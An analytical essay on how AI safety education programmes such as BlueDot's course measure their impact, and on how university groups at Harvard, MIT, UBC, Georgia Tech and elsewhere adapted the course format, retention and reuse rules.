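In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety, audited 17 of the field's talent programmes, including BlueDot. None had published a comparison group, none had chosen its measures of success before a round began, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. The programmes that mentioned a counterfactual effect had asked participants to estimate it.

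Thomas-Walters singled out BlueDot Impact's homepage claim that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of completing a course. BlueDot does not define an impactful role, say how many graduates it counted or explain how it found out what they were doing. It is also unclear whether someone who already had such a role could count. If about 70% of participants graduate, 25% of graduates is about 17.5% of the people who started. The 2022 analysis has faults, but it is better evidence because its denominator is known and its method is explained.

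Thomas-Walters argues that a job adds to the field only if the participant would not have got it without the programme and the employer would not have found somebody equally good. BlueDot's analysis of the 2022 course covers only the participant's side. Assessing the employer's side would mean asking hiring managers whom else they had considered.

Bernardi wrote in 2024 that course organisers would never know which steps people took because of the course, since participants were already interested in the topic. Thomas-Walters thinks they could make a reasonable estimate by comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out, a method economists call a regression discontinuity design. Application scores are imprecise, so people just above and just below the admission line should be similar in ability and motivation. A programme would take the scores it already has and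 look up who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. The size of any jump in that share at the admission line would be an estimate of the programme's effect. This requires no new survey and no change to admissions, though programmes would need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data.

Most programmes admit too few people to do this alone, and Thomas-Walters suggests pooling their data. BlueDot is an exception, with more than a thousand applications in a single round. It relied on grades and rarely used the total score, so the most natural comparison would be between the neutral applicants it accepted and those it rejected. The two groups would not be identical, because staff chose whom to accept. Rejected applicants can also read the syllabus for free, join a local group or apply again, so the comparison would measure what a place in a cohort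 adds to the free materials. That is arguably what BlueDot most needs to know.

Several people who run or fund similar programmes replied. One objection was that a few exceptional participants may account for most of a programme's value, and comparing applicants near the admission line leaves them out. Thomas-Walters answered that exceptional applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make more difference to people near the line. This is plausible but unproven, and a course could instead help its best participants most, for example by introducing them to an employer.

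Ryan Kidd of MATS, a research fellowship, replied that the program mainly aims to get talented people into the field as quickly as possible, even if many would have arrived eventually. Kidd also opposed another commenter's suggestion to choose among the best applicants by lottery, because mentors want the strongest fellows and a weaker cohort would waste their time. Thomas-Walters pointed out that a comparison using old applications avoids that problem and could also measure speed by recording how long each group took to find a first job.

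Kidd says that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, did detailed evaluations of MATS but never published them, and Kidd expects that it did the same for other large grantees. If so, Coefficient Giving, which is BlueDot's main funder, may have better evidence than the public does.

ML4Good, which runs short training courses in AI safety, responded by publishing an impact assessment that it had used only for a funding application. It said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next round. BlueDot does not appear to have replied, and the 25% claim was still on its homepage in November 2026.

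## How university groups changed the format

University groups took up the course within a year of its first public round. *AI safety university groups* lists nine that ran the alignment syllabus in spring 2022: Oxford, Cambridge, Georgia Tech, Virginia, Northwestern, Mila (an AI institute in Montreal), MIT, Harvard and Stanford. The recommended format was still the online course's, in which participants did the reading beforehand. The same source counts 16 groups with substantial AI safety activities of any kind, and about 30 by November 2022.

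By 2024 there were about 70 university AI safety groups worldwide, according to *AI safety university organizing*, which collects the views of organisers from 13 of them. The nonprofit Kairos, which funds and mentors student organisers, supported 65 organisers at 51 universities in autumn 2025. *Kairos has raised $50M to build talent infrastructure for AI safety* (2026) gives a figure of over 100 organisers a semester. Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, found groups at only 37 of the top 100 US universities.

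The total is probably well above 70 by now, but not every group runs this course. BlueDot estimated that more than 100 local groups were using its syllabuses at the end of 2023, which seems high compared with these figures unless many of those groups were in cities and workplaces rather than at universities.

### Harvard and MIT in autumn 2022

The best-documented adaptation came from two neighbouring groups, the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST), now called the AI Safety Student Team (AISST), and MIT AI Alignment (MAIA). HAIST started in spring 2022 with about 15 members. They met for two hours on Mondays, ate dinner, and spent roughly half the time silently reading a paper that they then discussed, so nobody had to prepare. That term HAIST also ran a cohort of AI Safety Fundamentals with take-home reading. Its organisers had therefore tried both formats before they planned a much larger course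 for the autumn.

HAIST and MAIA received more than 230 applications and enrolled about 130 of the applicants in 13 weekly cohorts, the organisers reported in *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*. About 60 were still attending near the end of the term. The organisers had advertised through computer science and mathematics mailing lists and through friends, and had presented alignment more as an interesting technical problem than as a moral cause. They had planned to spend more of the term on research and machine learning skills, but changed their plans because there were so many good applicants.

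Each cohort started with about ten people, twice as many as in 2021. A commenter from Stanford asked whether that had contributed to the losses, and the organisers don't seem to have answered. But starting large had an advantage, because the 60 people who remained still averaged between four and five in each of the 13 cohorts, close to the size EA Cambridge had started with. In *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative retrospective 2025-2026* (2026), organisers at Georgia Tech report that technical cohorts shrink by about half and work best with five or six people, so they recommend starting with 10 to 12.

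### Reading during the meeting

The main change was to have participants read during the session. They read the first text in silence, discussed it, read the second, and so on for two hours. The organisers chose short texts, which usually took no more than 20 minutes each to read, and printed them. They dropped the project phase and some topics, including governance, for which they ran separate cohorts.

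The course also became shorter with each revision:

| Version | Meetings | Reading | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Cambridge, 2021 | 7 of 1.5 hours | At home, about 2 hours a week | About 25 hours |
| Harvard and MIT, as run in autumn 2022 | 10 of 2 hours | In the meeting | 20 hours |
| Harvard and MIT, as planned that December | 9 of 2 hours | In the meeting | 18 hours |
| Harvard and MIT, as published | 8 of 2 hours | In the meeting | 16 hours |

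Participants in the published version therefore spend more time together than the online participants of 2021 did, but much less time on the course overall. If half of each meeting is spent reading, they read for about eight hours, compared with the 14 that EA Cambridge had scheduled. The difference in actual reading time is smaller if many people skip or skim the reading they are assigned at home.

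The organisers thought participants understood more when they read during the meeting, perhaps because they weren't rushing to finish beforehand and could ask a facilitator about whatever confused them. They also found the discussions better because everyone had just read the text. Alternating between reading and talking seemed to keep people alert for the full two hours. The organisers formed these impressions by comparing the autumn course with the previous spring's cohort, which had done the reading at home. They also had a term's more experience by the autumn, so the improvement can't all be due to reading in the meeting.

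The organisers could also see which readings failed. Cohorts met on different days, so when the first ones got little out of a text, the organisers could replace it before the others met. Sometimes they compared texts on the same topic by giving them to different cohorts.

The main difficulty with reading during meetings is slow readers, who took about one and a half times as long as fast readers at Harvard and MIT. With three texts that each take a fast reader 20 minutes, the fast reader spends half an hour of the meeting waiting. Harvard usually waited for the slowest person and gave the others printed further reading. For cohorts with bigger differences, the organisers advised starting the discussion before everyone had finished and encouraging slow readers to look at the texts in advance, which brings back some take-home reading for the people who find it hardest.

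Facilitators also have to keep closer track of time, because a discussion that runs over leaves less time for the next text. Sam Marks, who organised the course, wrote them a guide that suggests discussion times and readings to cut.

### What Harvard and MIT had that others may not

All but one of the facilitators had done research on the subject of their reading group. Most were PhD students, and the organisers had recruited most of them over the summer. HAIST held nearly all its meetings in its office near the students, with food at every session. More than a dozen organisers each worked over ten hours a week, though this included opening the office and running two retreats. The organisers recognised that smaller groups could not match this and advised them to get one or two programmes right before adding more.

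Some of these conditions are easier to reproduce than others. At the University of British Columbia (UBC), dinner cost 10 to 13 Canadian dollars per person, or about 560 to 730 dollars for a cohort of eight over seven weeks, which a small grant can cover. Finding a PhD student who works on alignment is much harder at a university where no professor does.

### Losses and misplaced material

The cohorts at MIT lost considerably more people than those at Harvard. The organisers suggested several reasons: MAIA had no office and met in scattered classrooms, it started later in the term, fewer friends had joined together, and MIT students might dislike reading groups. They later gave an attrition rate of around 40%, but a fall from 130 participants to 60 is a loss of 54%. The 40% figure probably refers to Harvard alone. If so, and if the two universities had enrolled equal numbers, MIT would have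 lost about two thirds.

Many participants named interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, as their favourite part of the course. It came in weeks seven and eight, when many people had already left. The organisers considered this a mistake and planned to introduce technical material sooner. That may well help, but the people who praised interpretability were the ones who had stayed, so it is unknown whether it would have kept the others.

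There is also a case for leaving some of the technical teaching until later. One organiser pointed out in the comments that an advert for an AI course attracts people who are excited about AI and don't much care about safety. If the course begins with several weeks on safety, they can leave before anyone has spent time teaching them technical skills, so on this view it is good that some people drop out.

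The introductory course also took up so much attention that experienced members had too little to do. MAIA did not run advanced meetings until late in the term. A student research programme started only in late October, and most participants did little research. Having too little for experienced members to do also affects the course, because people who finish it need a reason to stay, and some of them might become the next facilitators.

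### Whether participants changed their plans

At the end of the autumn course, participants gave it an average of 8.6 out of 10. Their average rating for how far they were considering a career in AI safety was 7.4, up from 4.7 at the start. The organisers warned that part of this increase was probably due to selection. Selection could explain most of it, because the two averages describe different sets of people. About 45% of participants answered the first survey and 65% the second, and around 40% dropped out in between.

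A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that 100 people start the course, and that everyone still attending answers each survey. The 60 who will stay begin with an average interest of 6.5, and the 40 who will leave begin at 2.0. The average at the start is then 4.7:

(60 × 6.5 + 40 × 2.0) / 100 = 4.7

If the 60 who stay finish at 7.4, their interest has risen by 0.9, and the other 1.8 points of the apparent rise come from the 40 leaving. If the leavers had instead started at an average of 3.5, the stayers would have started at 5.5 and gained 1.9. The full 2.7 is correct only if both groups were equally interested at the start, which seems unlikely. The low response rates add another error, which could make the rise look larger or smaller than it was. Comparing each person's first answer with their last would have removed the effect of dropout, at least for those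 who answered both times.

A 2024 course at UBC provides a partial check on the Harvard result. Lucy and Josh describe it in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*. It used the same basic format, with two-hour meetings that included dinner, about an hour of silent reading and an hour of discussion. Participants rated their agreement with the statement that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average was 3.41 out of 5 among 22 people at the first session and 3.69 among 16 at the last. This increase was 7% of the scale's range, compared with 27% at Harvard.

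Even this small rise could come entirely from dropout. If the 16 people counted at the end were all among the 22 counted at the start, and the missing six had started with an average of about 2.7, the people who stayed did not change on average. On the other hand, intending to pursue a career is a stronger commitment than considering one, and UBC had no successful alumni in the field to point to. Josh had hoped that strong arguments about AI risk would be enough to change many students' careers, and took the result as evidence against that. About seven people who took part in the group's activities now work on AI safety, although some might have done so anyway.

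### How far in-session reading spread

The Harvard and MIT version went up on the official course website, and by October 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism (2023), which supports effective altruism groups, was linking to it in a list of resources for organisers. At a workshop in August 2024, student organisers voted nine to two in favour of in-session reading. Supporters gave much the same reasons as Harvard, and added that printed texts keep people off their laptops. The vote recorded only the preferences of organisers at one workshop and didn't compare the results of the two formats. Many groups, perhaps most, still assigned reading at home.

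Some groups followed Harvard closely. Brown AI Safety Team's *Technical Program Syllabus Fall 2024* (2024) sets out eight weekly meetings, each with about an hour of reading and an hour of discussion, and no other work. The Columbia group's course, described in CAIAC's *Technical Fellowship*, also lasts eight weeks, includes dinner and requires no work between meetings. It lists the same example topics as Harvard's 2025 announcement, in the same order.

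By contrast, *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* (Yixiong and Parv, 2025) describes a six-week course at Georgia Tech, condensed from BlueDot's, with 90-minute meetings and 16 cohorts of six to eight people over the year. Fewer than 20% of participants became engaged members of the group, but more than 90% of its organisers and engaged members had taken the course. The following year, many participants stopped doing the reading or attending. The organisers are now considering longer meetings and moving the reading "back in-session".

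University groups may get better discussions by dropping take-home reading, but it is doubtful that they will keep more people. Georgia Tech's technical cohorts lost about half their members with take-home reading, and Harvard and MIT's cohorts together lost slightly more than half without it. In the same year, Georgia Tech's policy cohorts kept about 85% of their members. Retention may depend more on who joins and why than on where they read.

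### The versions running now

MAIA's course still has eight weekly meetings and no required work between them. MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved* describes cohorts of about ten people, each with two facilitators, that meet in MAIA's office with dinner provided. MAIA has therefore kept the large cohorts of 2022, but it has added a second facilitator and now has its own office. The course requires no background in AI, and the syllabus includes a self-paced introduction to machine learning. The autumn 2026 round began in the week of 28 September.

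The order of topics has changed less than the organisers' 2022 criticism might suggest. MIT AI Alignment's summer syllabus, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), places interpretability sixth of eight main topics. Other material that participants liked in 2022, on AI systems that satisfy the letter of their instructions or learn the wrong goal, now comes second and third. Governance has returned as the seventh topic.

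Harvard has kept its technical and policy courses separate. The policy fellowship lasts eight weeks, and MAIA also recommends it to its students. According to AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, which advertised the spring 2026 round, applicants should already know the basics of machine learning. AISST has typically received over a hundred applications a semester and accepted around half. Its facilitators are members with research experience, including older undergraduates. Four years ago they were nearly all PhD students or professionals, so the group now seems to produce many of its own facilitators.

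The two universities have handled online meetings differently. In 2022 the organisers did not know whether in-session reading would work on a video call. Harvard kept it only for in-person participants, according to *Summer AI safety intro fellowships in Boston and online*. Those who joined online in summer 2025 read for about an hour beforehand and met for one hour. MAIA's online summer course sets no outside work, but its cohorts are smaller, with about six people and one facilitator. Neither group has published a comparison.

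BAISH, in Buenos Aires, runs a more demanding version. Its *AI Safety Fundamentals* has nine discussion sessions on BlueDot's alignment course and four sessions for a personal project with a mentor. Participants prepare for two to three hours a week and meet for two and a half hours on Friday afternoons. To earn a certificate, they must attend seven of the nine discussions and finish the project. The course takes at least 50 hours, about three times as long as MIT's.

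An organiser at the University of Buenos Aires wrote in 2024 that most participants there did read beforehand. However, almost nobody did the exercises, which was also true of the first online round. The organisers began splitting the meeting at the start, so people who had done the work could go straight to open questions while the others heard a summary.

Making the project compulsory also avoids a problem UBC had. Its organisers offered an optional project during a mid-term break, and nobody completed one. They then held a short project event the week before final exams, and two people came. Lucy and Josh concluded that they could have made a project part of the course and told people so at the start.

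A group can also start with much less than Harvard had. In Christchurch, New Zealand, students used BlueDot's materials to run an eight-week course for about nine people a week, most of them studying computer science. One organiser did not feel ready to teach when the course began. The same organiser estimated the work at 150 hours, or nearly 17 per regular participant. The student computer science society helped advertise the course, and the local effective altruism group paid some of the costs.

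Many of the Christchurch participants came out of an interest in AI but did not know why its safety mattered. The organiser thought BlueDot's readings spent too little time on this, probably because people who apply to BlueDot are already convinced, and planned to spend the first week on the basic argument. Participants also kept to their existing friends and were reluctant to voice opinions they were unsure of. The organiser later thought an introductory pizza session would have helped.

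Groups can share administration through AI Safety Collab, which offers a common timetable, templates and facilitator training for an eight-week course with four optional project weeks. *AI Safety Collab 2025 Summer local organizer sign-ups open* (2025) gives a completion rate of 63% for earlier rounds. AI Safety Collab's technical track uses the AI Safety Atlas, a textbook that UBC also chose, instead of BlueDot's syllabus. Lucy and Josh found the textbook more even in difficulty than readings from many sources, although a couple of their students wanted more varied perspectives.

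### BlueDot's rules for reuse

Local organisers can use BlueDot's courses without asking for permission. Under the terms in Landes's *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)*, they may share and adapt the reading lists, exercises, sample answers and discussion documents if they make clear who is running the course, credit BlueDot and do not hold it liable for mistakes. BlueDot does not own many of the readings it links to, so groups may need the owners' permission to translate or copy them, including when printing them for in-session reading.

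Under BlueDot's rules, a student society can advertise a course "based on" BlueDot's and issue its own certificates, but cannot call it the BlueDot AGI Strategy course or claim a collaboration that BlueDot has not agreed to. An earlier version of the rules, BlueDot Impact's *Running versions of our courses*, also told groups not to use the name "AI Safety Fundamentals" in a confusing way. MAIA and the Buenos Aires group both use that name today. Confusion is less likely now that BlueDot has dropped the name, and the Buenos Aires group describes its course as unofficial.

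BlueDot also publishes most of its software and its facilitator training materials, but it does not host the software for local groups or train their facilitators. It asks the groups to report how many people finished and whether anyone stood out. If enough groups did so, BlueDot would have the completion figures that are missing for most universities.

In an official BlueDot cohort, by contrast, the local facilitator must have worked for BlueDot before or know the field very well, and BlueDot pays them its normal rate. Every participant applies through BlueDot's usual process, and those who get in receive its certificate, access to its Slack workspace and career support. If too few local applicants meet the standard, the cohort does not run. That would be an obstacle on many campuses because BlueDot gives undergraduates lower priority. Landes recommends the option mainly for places with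 many strong candidates.
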